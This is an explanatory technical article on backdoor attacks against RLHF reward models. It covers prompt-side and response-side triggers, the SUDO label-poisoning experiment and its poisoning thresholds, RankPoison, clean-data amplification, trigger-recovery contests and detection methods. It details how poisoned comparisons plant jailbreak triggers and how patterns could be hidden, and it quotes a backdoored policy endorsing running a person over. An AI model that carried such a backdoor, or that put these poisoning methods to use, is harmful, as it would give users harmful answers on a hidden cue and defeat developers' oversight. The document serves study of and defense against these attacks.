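# Prompt-Side and Response-Side Triggers in Backdoored Reward Models

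## How a reward model shapes a chat model, and where a trigger can sit

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on human judgments about which of two answers is better, then use its scores to train a chat model, called the policy. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, so someone who corrupts the reward model can change how the policy behaves without modifying it directly.

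A backdoor is a corruption that takes effect only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. The payload is the behavior the attacker wants from the trained policy, such as helping with harmful requests or praising a brand. A reward model takes both a prompt and an answer as input, so an attacker can put the trigger in either.

Attackers can introduce a backdoor in several ways. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, consider a dishonest annotator. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, consider someone who covertly adds comparisons to a public dataset that developers later download. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) points out that developers could also unknowingly adopt a poisoned reward model from a public repository.

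### The training pipeline

Training starts from a pretrained language model, which can continue a text but holds a conversation badly. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it to imitate example answers. The SFT model replies in the right format, though not yet reliably, and the policy starts from it. Rando and Tramèr also built their reward models from the SFT model, by adding a layer that outputs a single number.

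Next, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Each comparison is recorded as the prompt p, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The poisoning rate is the share of these records that the attacker controls.

The reward model assigns a score r(p, x) to each prompt p and answer x. To fit the scores to the records, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person would pick the chosen answer as

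P = σ( r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected) ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss for one record is −ln P, and training adjusts the network to make the average loss small. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would change nothing.

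### One comparison in numbers

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbor's house while she is away. Answer A declines, answer B explains how to force the lock, and the annotator chooses A. The untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.7. The chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score is −0.5. The formula converts this gap into a probability of 0.38 that a person would choose A, and the loss is −ln 0.38, or 0.97.

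The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is P − 1, here −0.62, so a training step pushes A's score up and B's score down, each with a strength of 0.62. If one step moved the scores by exactly that much, A would score 0.82 and B 0.08. The gap would be 0.74, the probability 0.68 and the loss 0.39. A real step changes the network's weights, so it also moves the scores of many similar answers, which is how one label affects prompts that no annotator has seen. The push weakens as the gap grows, to 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.05 at a gap of 3.

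An attacker can poison a record by naming B as the chosen answer. If the reward model has already reached a gap of 2 in favor of A, the gap for that record is −2, the loss is 2.13 and the push is 0.88, about seven times the push from a correctly labeled record. Even so, a few flipped labels on their own have little effect. If the attacker flips one label in twenty for this pair, the average loss is smallest where P = 0.95 for answer A, which is a gap of 2.94, so the reward model still ranks A well above B.

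Adding a marker word to the prompts of the flipped records keeps them from contradicting the clean ones, because the inputs now differ. The reward model can fit both by scoring A above B without the word and B above A with it. Rando and Tramèr did this with the word SUDO, and their reward models lost almost no accuracy on ordinary prompts.

### From scores to behavior

In the last stage of training, the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable. One such algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each score with a prediction from another network, the value model. The score minus the prediction is the answer's advantage. The update raises the answer's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

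Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average, instead of using a value model. If four answers score 1, 1, 1 and 5, their average is 2, so the last answer has an advantage of +3 and the others have −1, before GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores. When all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and, as Lambert explains, so is the update from that prompt.

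Best-of-N is a simpler method that samples N answers, keeps the one with the highest score, and often uses the selected answers for another round of supervised fine-tuning. Baumgärtner and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt and repeated the cycle three times.

In all three methods, the policy learns from answers it produced itself. A reward model may give some string a very high score, but that score does not affect the policy until the policy writes the string.

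Developers often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the SFT model's output probabilities. With it, training maximizes the average of

r(p, x) − β ln( policy's probability of x / SFT model's probability of x )

over the policy's own answers, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a weak defense against a large planted reward. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, began their policy training with β at 0.2. At that setting, making an answer ten times as probable costs 0.2 × ln 10, or 0.46 points, so a pattern worth three points more than pays for the move.

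RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes it alongside training on verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Lambert also says that KL penalties have become less common in training for reasoning. Training on verifiable rewards can be backdoored too. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) planted a jailbreak trigger by adding a small amount of poisoned data to the training set.

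### Two places for a trigger

A prompt-side trigger is a signal in the input whose presence changes which answers the reward model scores higher. For a harmful request p, Rando and Tramèr define success by a pair of inequalities:

r(p, safe) > r(p, harmful)

r(p + trigger, safe) < r(p + trigger, harmful)

The answers are the same in both lines. Only the prompt has changed, and the order has reversed.

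A response-side trigger is a pattern in the answer that raises the score whatever the answer's merit. For most prompts p and answers x,

r(p, x with pattern) > r(p, x).

Response-side and prompt-side triggers require the reward model to learn different kinds of rules. A response-side trigger can add a flat bonus to the score of any answer that contains it. A flat bonus has no effect on the prompt side, because every answer to the prompt receives it and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's score from another's. It also cancels in GRPO and best-of-N, which compare answers to the same prompt. A prompt-side trigger therefore has to interact with the content of the answers, reversing the reward model's preference between them.

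*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests both positions. One test question asks which US state grows the most peaches. Adding SUDO to the end of the question made a poisoned reward model switch from scoring "California" higher to scoring "Georgia" higher, with both answers unchanged. In the response-side test, the researchers left the question alone and appended a sentence to the worse answer stating that it was helpful and safe, and a warning to the better one. This reversed some rankings even in unpoisoned reward models. The appended sentences therefore exploit a weakness left by ordinary training rather than a backdoor, which suggests that an attacker who plants a response-side trigger may be strengthening an existing tendency.

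A trigger's position also affects how easily a defender can detect it inside the reward model. The same researchers trained a classifier to recognize manipulated inputs from the poisoned model's internal activations. On harmlessness data, it reached 74% accuracy for the appended sentences and 54%, close to guessing, for SUDO. The classifier used activations at the answer's words, which makes a prompt-side trigger harder to detect. When they first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates them into more distinct features, accuracy rose to 98% for the appended sentences and 93% for SUDO.

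### Two uses of a response-side trigger

Sometimes the pattern is itself the payload, so the attack succeeds once the policy produces it. Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted a model to mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, in a favorable or unfavorable light, so they wrote answers that did this and labeled them as preferred.

In other cases the pattern has no value of its own but raises the score of an answer that would otherwise score badly. Shen and colleagues tested this on reward models alone. They put "GOOD!" in front of answers in 1% of the training data and labeled those answers as preferred. In a second version they used the sentence "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!". They then added the same words to rejected answers in the test data. Averaged over four datasets, their 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked the altered answer first in 85.5% of cases with the single word and 88.4% with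 the sentence. With the single word, its accuracy on clean comparisons fell only from 75.3% to 74.6%. Shen and colleagues doubted that the attack was practical because most institutions guard their training data carefully. That is less reassuring when developers use public comparison datasets, a practice that Baumgärtner and colleagues set out to exploit.

An attack can have a high success rate on such a test without making a policy trained on the same reward model give bad answers. Suppose a good answer is worth 2 points, a bad one is worth 0, and a pattern adds 3 to either. The bad answer with the pattern scores 3 and beats the plain good answer, so the attack on the ranking has worked. But the good answer with the pattern scores 5, so a policy that can produce both will drift toward good answers that open with "GOOD!", and the attacker will have changed only how the answers open. To get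 bad answers from the policy, the attacker needs a reward model that scores a bad answer with the pattern above a good answer with the pattern, which again requires an interaction rather than a flat bonus.

### Who supplies the trigger

A prompt-side trigger has to be in the prompts that the policy receives during training. Rando and Tramèr's annotator writes prompts that end in the trigger and labels the more harmful of two model-generated answers as better. The attack depends on developers reusing the same prompts in the PPO stage, which Rando and Tramèr call a crucial assumption. If the developers drew fresh prompts for PPO, the corrupted preference would remain in the reward model but would not affect the policy, because no prompt would contain the trigger.

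A response-side trigger has to appear in the policy's own samples. The attacker can put it into the comparisons, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did by injecting complete pairs, although this takes more access than Rando and Tramèr's annotator has. The attacker can't insert it during reinforcement learning, because the policy writes the answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues' preferred answers were also used for supervised fine-tuning, so the policy had already been trained on the pattern before reinforcement learning began.

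A policy trained with a prompt-side trigger acts normally until an input contains the trigger, so a tester who does not know the trigger word is unlikely to find the behavior. A response-side trigger changes the policy's ordinary answers, and anyone who reads enough of them can notice the pattern. Some of Baumgärtner and colleagues' policies ended up naming the target in almost every answer, even when the prompt had nothing to do with it. An attacker could hide the pattern by making the reward depend on the prompt as well, so that the pattern earns extra reward only on certain topics or next to a certain cue. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest doing this with more targeted poisoning data, but did not try it.

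Both attacks require the policy to sample the payload, because a reward can reinforce harmful compliance only if the policy sometimes complies when the trigger is present. If 5% of the training prompts carry a prompt-side trigger and the policy complies with one in ten of those, one sample in 200 earns the corrupted reward. The attacker controls the 5% through the poisoning rate. Rando and Tramèr expect a higher rate to help the policy find the rewarded behavior, since harmful compliance then earns a reward on more prompts.

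Only the response-side attack requires the policy to sample the trigger as well as the payload. When the trigger is itself the payload, the policy only has to mention the brand sometimes. When the two are separate, both must appear in the same answer. If the policy writes the trigger once in a million answers and the payload once in ten, and the two are independent, one answer in ten million earns the reward. A common phrase such as "that is a good question" may appear often enough without any help. A random string of characters almost certainly will not, and whether training ever reaches it depends on how often the policy samples it and how many answers the policy produces during training.

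## The SUDO experiment: a word in the prompt that reverses the reward

Rando and Tramèr published the SUDO experiment in 2023, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Those models are now small and old, but the experiment is still useful because it measured the reward model and the policy separately. Mislabeling one comparison in 200 was enough to make the reward model prefer harmful answers more often than not when SUDO was present, but the policy trained on its scores stayed safe until the researchers mislabeled about one in 20.

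### The annotator's attack

Rando and Tramèr based the annotator's role on a procedure Anthropic described in 2022. An annotator writes a prompt, receives two answers from a model without safety training, and marks the less harmful one. The attacker is a dishonest annotator who ends the prompt in SUDO and marks the more harmful answer, but can't write the answers or intervene once PPO begins.

The attacker wants the policy to give harmful answers to any request that contains the word, even on topics absent from the poisoned records, and to behave safely otherwise. Most earlier backdoors in language models were narrower, such as making a model speak badly of one chosen film.

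Harmlessness data is supposed to contain harmful requests, since the training is meant to penalize harmful answers to them. A reviewer therefore can't find the attacker's records by searching for harmful prompts. SUDO looks odd at the end of a sentence, but Rando and Tramèr also trained reward models with six other triggers, including a single dollar sign and a row of question marks, and saw similar trends. A more promising defense would be to have one person write the prompts and another rank the answers, so that an attacker would control only half of each record. They mention this option, which Anthropic had not explored because a single annotator per prompt gave good results.

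Hiring annotators was too expensive for the study, so the researchers simulated the attack on about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic's public harmlessness data. They picked records at random, added SUDO to the prompts and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They altered 212 records at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 4,253 at 10%.

### What happened to the reward model

The researchers tested each reward model on about 2,200 held-out comparisons, once with the prompts unchanged and once with SUDO at the end of every prompt. A model is correct when it scores the answer people preferred above the other one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model got right.

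| Poisoning rate | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with SUDO | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with SUDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changes, so a developer who checks the reward model on clean test data will find nothing wrong. When the prompt contains SUDO, poisoning just 0.5% of the data lowers the 7B model's accuracy from 73.3% to 42.5%, which means it scores the harmful answer higher more often than not.

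At a 5% poisoning rate, the 7B reward model agrees with people on 74.4% of ordinary comparisons, so if SUDO reversed every ranking, it would agree on 25.6% rather than zero. With the trigger it agrees on 28.2%, so the reversal is nearly complete. Doubling the poisoning rate to 10% strengthens the reversal by only one more point. At 0.5%, the reversal is partial.

Accuracy measures only which answer scored higher. Rando and Tramèr also looked at the margin, the score of the safe answer minus the score of the harmful one. In an unpoisoned reward model, pairs with a large margin keep it when SUDO is added. As the poisoning rate rises, the pairs with the largest positive margins without SUDO come to have the most negative margins with it. So the reward model has learned to reverse its usual scoring of harmfulness when SUDO is present, and the reversal gets stronger with more poison.

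The attacker gains little from carefully choosing which records to poison. The researchers tried poisoning only comparisons in which one answer was much more harmful than the other. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, this worked less well than random selection (the reward model's accuracy was 49.1% with SUDO in the prompt). It worked better than random selection at 3% (29.0% accuracy) and equally well at 5%. Poisoning only conversations about murder gave 30.2% accuracy at 3%. The researchers describe their test sets as the same for all models, which would mean that about 1,300 records about murder reversed the reward model's judgment of harmful requests in general.

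### What happened to the policy

PPO then trained 7B and 13B policies using the poisoned 7B reward models. It made one pass, or epoch, over the same prompts used to train the reward models, including those ending in SUDO.

To test a policy, the researchers used 224 held-out prompts, each with and without SUDO. They generated answers by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and scored them with a clean reward model. They removed SUDO from the prompts before scoring, so any difference in score came from the answers alone. Without poisoning, adding SUDO had no effect on the scores.

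At 4% poisoning, the policies were still safe with SUDO. At 5%, the backdoor appeared in both policy sizes, and at 10% it was stronger. One test prompt is about whether to run over someone who is standing in front of the car and won't move. With SUDO added, the 13B policy trained at 4% poisoning replied "Sorry, what was that?", while the one trained at 5% agreed and said that running the person over was the only way to get them out of the way.

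Policies kept their average harmlessness score on ordinary prompts at every poisoning rate, which Rando and Tramèr count as keeping the backdoor hidden. But in their published samples, policies of both sizes trained at 10% poisoning often answered ordinary prompts with only three dots, which is harmless but useless. Anyone who tried such a chatbot would see that something had gone wrong in training, though not necessarily that it had a backdoor. At 5%, the sampled answers to ordinary prompts were mostly short refusals.

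### Why the policy needed ten times as much poison

A higher poisoning rate puts SUDO into a larger share of the PPO prompts and makes the reward model prefer harmful answers more strongly when the prompt contains SUDO. Rando and Tramèr give both effects as reasons why a higher rate helps the attacker.

The reward model's accuracy doesn't explain the threshold. With SUDO in the prompt, accuracy was almost the same at 4% poisoning (30.4%) and 5% (28.2%), yet only the policy at 5% had a working backdoor. The size of the reward gap between harmful answers and refusals could matter more. PPO reinforces a harmful answer much less when it scores 0.1 points above a refusal than when it scores 2 points above.

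Rando and Tramèr also ran PPO for two epochs at a poisoning rate of 3%, where one epoch had failed. Two epochs succeeded, but the backdoor was weaker than the one from a single epoch at 5%. Two epochs at 3% present about 2,550 prompts with SUDO (about 1,280 per epoch), while one epoch at 5% presents about 2,130. Because the run with more triggered prompts produced the weaker backdoor, they conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts seen in training.

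That rules out exposure as the whole explanation, but leaves two other possible causes. At 3% poisoning, the reward model was less thoroughly reversed, and triggered prompts were a smaller share of the mix. The smaller share could matter on its own. Suppose the policy initially complies with one in five harmful requests, with or without SUDO. In 1,000 answers at 5% poisoning, it earns a reward for complying 10 times with SUDO present and takes a penalty for complying 190 times without it, or 19 penalties for each reward. At 3%, the counts are 6 and 194, or about 32 penalties for each reward. A second epoch doubles both counts without changing the ratio.

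Until the network treats prompts with SUDO differently, the penalties lower compliance on all prompts, which leaves fewer compliant answers for the corrupted reward to reinforce. The network therefore has to learn the trigger-specific behavior before it learns to refuse in general. This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it here. PPO runs that kept one reward model fixed and varied only the share of triggered prompts would show how much of the threshold comes from each cause.

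The single-topic attack is consistent with this. When all the poisoned records were about murder, a 3% poisoning rate was enough to backdoor the policy after one epoch. If the triggered prompts are all of one kind, a larger share of the prompts of that kind carry the trigger, and the policy has less to generalize from. The backdoor worked well on murder but only to a limited extent on other harmful topics. If the reward model's scores did reverse across topics, then most of that generality was lost in PPO.

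### How clean data can strengthen a trigger

In the counting example, clean data works against the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found settings in which it works in the attacker's favor. Their account helps explain how 212 records among 42,500 could give the reward model such a specific rule in the SUDO experiment.

In the main experiment, a language model instructed to speak German wrote lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the second copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it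 did not. Extra training on only the 5,000 original lists, for the same number of steps, did not have this effect.

Their explanation is that the task of continuing a number sequence and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned lists, so either one could account for the German. Training favors the smallest change to the network that fits the data, and linking German to the task requires a smaller change because the task makes up most of the prompt. This link doesn't show in ordinary conversation, where no one asks for number sequences. In clean lists, the task appears without German, so only the name can explain the difference.

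Clarke and colleagues put this into a small regression model. It predicts the fraction L of the hidden trait that appears when an ordinary question contains the trigger:

L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + m·n_c) )

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and m measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant a measures the resistance to crediting the task, and c, which is much larger, measures the resistance to crediting the trigger. For illustration, the researchers set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, m is 0 and L stays at 3%.

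The experiments are consistent with the formula in that a match was needed. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. An image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7, then tested the patch on digits they had not poisoned. The patch made the classifier answer 7 in 9.8% of cases. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, whereas adding the same number of images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

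The clean comparisons provide an almost ideal contrast to the SUDO records. They use harmful requests from the same dataset and the same kinds of answers, but have no trigger and the opposite label. A reward model trained on the poisoned records alone could fit them by preferring harmful answers everywhere. The clean records rule that out and leave SUDO as the explanation for the reversed labels. A side experiment by Clarke and colleagues resembles this more closely than the German lists do. Training on risky financial advice made a model misbehave on every prompt, but adding a trigger to that data and mixing in general instruction data confined the misbehavior to prompts with the trigger.

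The comparison is limited because Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models and an image classifier on purpose-built data, with no reward model and no PPO. They cite the 5% threshold from the SUDO experiment as a case in which clean data weakens a poison. Both effects can be real, since contrast can help the reward model learn the rule while dilution makes PPO less likely to pass it on. There is a hint of dilution in their own results. When the poison was very sparse, adding more clean data lowered the German rate again once a training batch held fewer than one poisoned example on average.

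If a developer suspects an annotator, trains a model on that annotator's records alone, and finds no triggered behavior, the records may still be unsafe in the full dataset.

### What the policy had to discover

Since the annotator's prompts supply SUDO, the policy only had to produce harmful compliance now and then for PPO to reinforce.

The policy could probably find rewarded answers easily. It started from an SFT model whose safety training was incomplete, since PPO with a clean reward model still raised its harmlessness scores substantially. Rando and Tramèr do not report how often the SFT model complied with harmful requests after SUDO, the sampling rate that matters here. The answers PPO settled on were also simple. Several of the safe policies answered request after request with "Please don't do this", and the 13B policy trained at 10% poisoning answered triggered requests with "Yes!"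 or "Got it!". A model that writes ordinary English will sometimes begin an answer with "Yes", so the policy did not have to find a rare string.

Rando and Tramèr also left the poisoned records in the supervised fine-tuning data, so the policy had already trained on harmful answers to prompts ending in SUDO before PPO began. This could have made the policy more likely to sample such answers at the start of reinforcement learning. They say they did this for simplicity and that the attack also works when the fine-tuning data is benign. They give no figures for that version, so it is unclear whether the threshold stays at 5%.

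The researchers tested fine-tuning alone by training 7B models on data poisoned at 5% and 10%, without PPO. The models imitated a few thousand harmful answers in training, but adding SUDO to unseen prompts did not produce a general jailbreak. The researchers credit PPO with spreading the behavior to new prompts and topics.

The control doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped PPO discover compliant answers. If it used greedy decoding, as the main test did, it tested only each model's most probable answer. Suppose fine-tuning raised the chance of compliance after SUDO from 2% to 20%. Greedy decoding would still return a refusal, so the model would look unaffected, but PPO samples its answers and would have ten times as many compliant ones to reward. Measuring the compliance rate over many sampled answers before PPO would show whether fine-tuning had this effect.

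### Is RLHF robust to this attack?

Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack because an annotator would need to control 5% of the data, which may be impractical. They suggest that training on noisy labels from annotators who often disagree also makes RLHF resistant to malicious labels. The reward model results count against that explanation, because the label noise enters through the reward model, and 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt it.

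The 5% threshold also depends on the training setup. Training with PPO for two epochs lowered it to 3%, and so did choosing a narrower target. A developer who trains a safe-looking policy for longer, or reuses the reward model in a later project, might bring out a backdoor that did not show after one epoch. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, had a lower threshold in later experiments.

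The simulation differs from a real attack in several ways. For example, the prompts and answers came from Anthropic's earlier data collection, not from the models under attack. In a real attack, an annotator could look for requests that the target model already partly complies with. This would probably help the attacker, but selecting the most harmful records helped only slightly, which suggests that the gain might be modest, at least for the reward model.

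Other assumptions favor the attacker. The attack needs PPO to reuse the annotator's prompts, and nobody in the simulation checks the labels. A second reader would repeatedly disagree with an annotator who labels the harmful answer harmless in every record. Rando and Tramèr reply that preference data is hard to curate, and that checking it would be even harder if developers automatically collected feedback from millions of chatbot users.

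The experiments don't settle whether the threshold should be stated as a share of the dataset or as a number of poisoned records. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a test in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, whatever the size of the dataset. If the same held for RLHF, collecting more clean comparisons would give no protection. In the run with two epochs at 3%, however, the share seemed to matter more than the number. But the document experiment involved neither a reward model nor PPO, and the SUDO experiment never changed the size of the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned records fixed.

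The threshold did not visibly differ between the 7B and 13B models, but those sizes are less than a factor of two apart. Training was also fragile, and the researchers had to add garbled text to the reward model's data as rejected answers and adjust settings such as the KL penalty to keep the policies from degenerating. The threshold could be higher or lower in a more stable pipeline. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that one epoch of PPO failed to pass on a general backdoor, meant to work on any harmful request, when the attacker controlled less than 5% of the comparisons.

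### Recovering the trigger from a trained model

A defender who receives only the finished policy has to find an unknown string. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that tested this. The organizers used the SUDO method to train five Llama 2 models of 7B parameters, each with a different trigger, such as "CalatheaOrnata" or "ILoveAppleJuice". They poisoned 25% of the comparisons, far above the threshold, to make every backdoor strong. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible when added to any prompt. The tokenizer offers about 32,000 choices for each position. A clean reward model scored the answers, so lower totals were better.

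The five models' average scores summed to 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the real triggers. The best three of the 12 valid submissions reached totals of −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4, while five teams' totals stayed above zero. One contestant, Krystof Mitka, recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and all of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except the exclamation mark.

The top two teams compared the five models' embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent each token. All five models came from the same base model, so a token's embedding should be nearly the same in all of them unless the token appeared unusually often in one model's training data. The comparison cut the search to between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models. For one model, Mitka found the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" this way and guessed the rest, helped by the organizers' hint that some triggers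 were readable English. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several models built from the same base with different triggers. Instead of comparing embeddings, the third-placed team searched for strings that made harmful answers more probable, and its results were clearly weaker.

A string can also work without being the planted trigger. The winning team's string for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model shared no tokens with the real trigger and produced worse answers (−7.1 against −5.2). A defender who found only that string would know that the model could be jailbroken, but not that it had a backdoor, because many models without one can be jailbroken too.

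Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, used the same five models to test ReGap, a measure that could reveal a trigger. ReGap infers rewards from the policy. Under the usual KL-penalized objective, the ratio of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the starting model is proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. The logarithm of this ratio therefore serves as an implicit reward. ReGap is the implicit reward of a harmless answer minus that of a harmful one. If training made the harmless answer 10 times as probable and the harmful one 100 times, ReGap is ln 10 − ln 100, or about −2.3. A negative value means the implicit reward favors the harmful answer.

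With no added string, ReGap was negative for about 20% of prompts. Triggers from the other four models raised this to about 40%, and each model's own trigger raised it to nearly 99%. The separation is impressive, but Xie and colleagues supplied the true trigger and also used it to generate the harmful answers for the comparison. The result shows that ReGap can identify a trigger when given one, but finding one still requires a search through the possible strings. Their paper also introduces a search method, ReMiss, which generates jailbreaking suffixes, but its reported tests are on ordinary chat models.

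Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for suspicious prompts instead of trying to recover the trigger string. They fine-tuned a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then searched for prompts on which the two still differed. A backdoor should cause such differences because the ordinary prompts never set it off. For two of the contest models, they ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of the difference. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order gives about 0.31, the method scored 0.88 and 0.91. A defender can use the ranking to decide where to look, but it does not supply the trigger. The pool also included a few groups that the researchers had specified because they resembled likely triggers. The researchers describe the contest models as poisoned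 through direct preference optimization, whereas the contest report says they were poisoned through RLHF. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also says the "CalatheaOrnata" model was produced with a poisoned reward model followed by reinforcement learning.

Haselhorst and colleagues also describe a scanner called Trigger-in-the-Haystack, which tries to make a model repeat poisoned training examples it has memorized and so could recover the actual string. It may work less well on a policy with benign fine-tuning data, because PPO trains the policy on its own answers and does not train it to reproduce the annotator's prompts. It is also unclear how well any of these methods would work near the 5% threshold, since all the contest models had five times that much poison.

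## Other prompt-trigger experiments: longer answers, direct preference training and verifiable rewards

Rando and Tramèr's policies needed about ten times as much poison as their reward models. Their SUDO experiment used only one main payload, one training method, one kind of trigger and one source of reward, so we can't tell from it which of these determined how much poison the policies needed. Other researchers have varied each of these factors, but their models and datasets also differ, so comparisons between the studies are rough.

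### Longer answers as the payload

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) chose longer answers as the payload, which cost more on commercial services that charge by the token. The trigger is the word "How" in a question, which real users often write. Unlike Rando and Tramèr's annotator, who writes prompts, this attacker can only flip labels on existing comparisons, but can search the whole dataset for the best labels to flip.

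Wang and colleagues describe an earlier attack, BadGPT (Shi et al., 2023), as a simple example of a reward model backdoor. Shi and colleagues inserted the trigger word "cf" into prompts so that the reward model would give higher scores to text with positive sentiment. Language models already produce text with positive sentiment, as they do long answers.

RankPoison selects which labels to flip in three steps. The first keeps comparisons in which the question contains "How" and people preferred the shorter answer. Flipping the label on one of these teaches the reward model that the longer answer was better.

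The second step protects the safety training, because an obviously harmful policy would reveal the attack. Suppose a clean reward model scores the preferred answer d points above the other. Flipping the label raises the loss on that record by exactly d, from −ln σ(d) to −ln σ(−d). The loss goes from 0.05 to 3.05 with a gap of 3 points, and from 0.60 to 0.80 with a gap of 0.2. RankPoison keeps the records with the smallest gaps as candidates for flipping, because their two answers are about equally safe and a flipped label teaches little about harm. Among these, the third step flips those with the largest differences in length, up to 5% of the training data.

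Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons labeled for harmlessness, and PPO. The table compares clean and poisoned training.

| Measure | "How" questions, clean | "How" questions, poisoned | Other questions, clean | Other questions, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 32.9% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 44.3% |
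| Policy's average answer length, in tokens | 65.3 | 80.8 | 62.3 | 71.1 |
| Policy's harmful answers | 1.9% | 2.6% | 8.5% | 14.3% |

The poisoned policy gave a longer answer than the clean policy to 70.15% of the questions with "How" and to 54.37% of the others. If poisoning had made no difference, both figures would be about 50%, or slightly less because of ties.

The reward model learned the intended rule almost perfectly, since its preference for length changed only when the question contained "How". The policy was less selective, and its answers grew by 15.6 tokens on "How" questions and by 8.8 tokens on the rest. This is probably because the poisoned reward model only mildly preferred short answers on other questions. In the SUDO experiment, the reward model penalized harmful compliance on ordinary prompts, which discouraged the policy from producing the payload without the trigger.

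The policy didn't have to discover the payload, because when it samples several answers to one question, some are longer than others. PPO can therefore reinforce length from the first batch. Even so, a corrupted reward model did not guarantee a changed policy. When Wang and colleagues flipped randomly chosen "How" records instead, again 5% of the data, the reward model still scored the longer answer higher in 58.6% of cases. But the policy's answers to "How" questions averaged 67.1 tokens, hardly more than the clean policy's 65.3. A failure to discover longer answers can't explain this result, but a small reward difference might, because random selection doesn't favor pairs with a large difference in length.

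In a version without a trigger, Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels toward answers with more exclamation marks. The rate of exclamation marks was 1.70% in the clean policy's answers and 76.31% in the poisoned policy's, so PPO can make an uncommon pattern dominant. However, the 1.70% was measured after clean training, so it isn't the poisoned run's starting rate.

A developer might try to remove the flipped records by deleting the 5% of training examples with the highest loss. Against the length attack without a trigger, this lowered the share of longer answers only from 73.1% to 65.3%, and harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter probably worked poorly because RankPoison's second step selects flips that add little loss.

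### Training on the comparisons directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model, and the policy writes no answers during training. The loss for one comparison is

−ln σ( β ln( policy's probability of chosen / SFT model's probability of chosen ) − β ln( policy's probability of rejected / SFT model's probability of rejected ) ).

Both terms inside σ are implicit rewards of the kind Xie and colleagues used to measure backdoors. The gap is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. A training step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, each with strength β × σ(−gap).

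That strength depends on how far the policy has moved from the SFT model, not on how probable the chosen answer was to begin with. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the strength is β/2. With β at 0.1, the push is 0.05 whether the policy would write the answer one time in ten or one time in a billion. In PPO, by contrast, the average push on an answer is proportional to the policy's probability of sampling it.

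The push also lasts a long time. It falls from 0.05 to 0.01 when the gap reaches 2.2. At this β, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's has by then grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. An attacker who writes a rare pattern into a preferred answer can therefore teach it to the policy without waiting for the policy to produce it.

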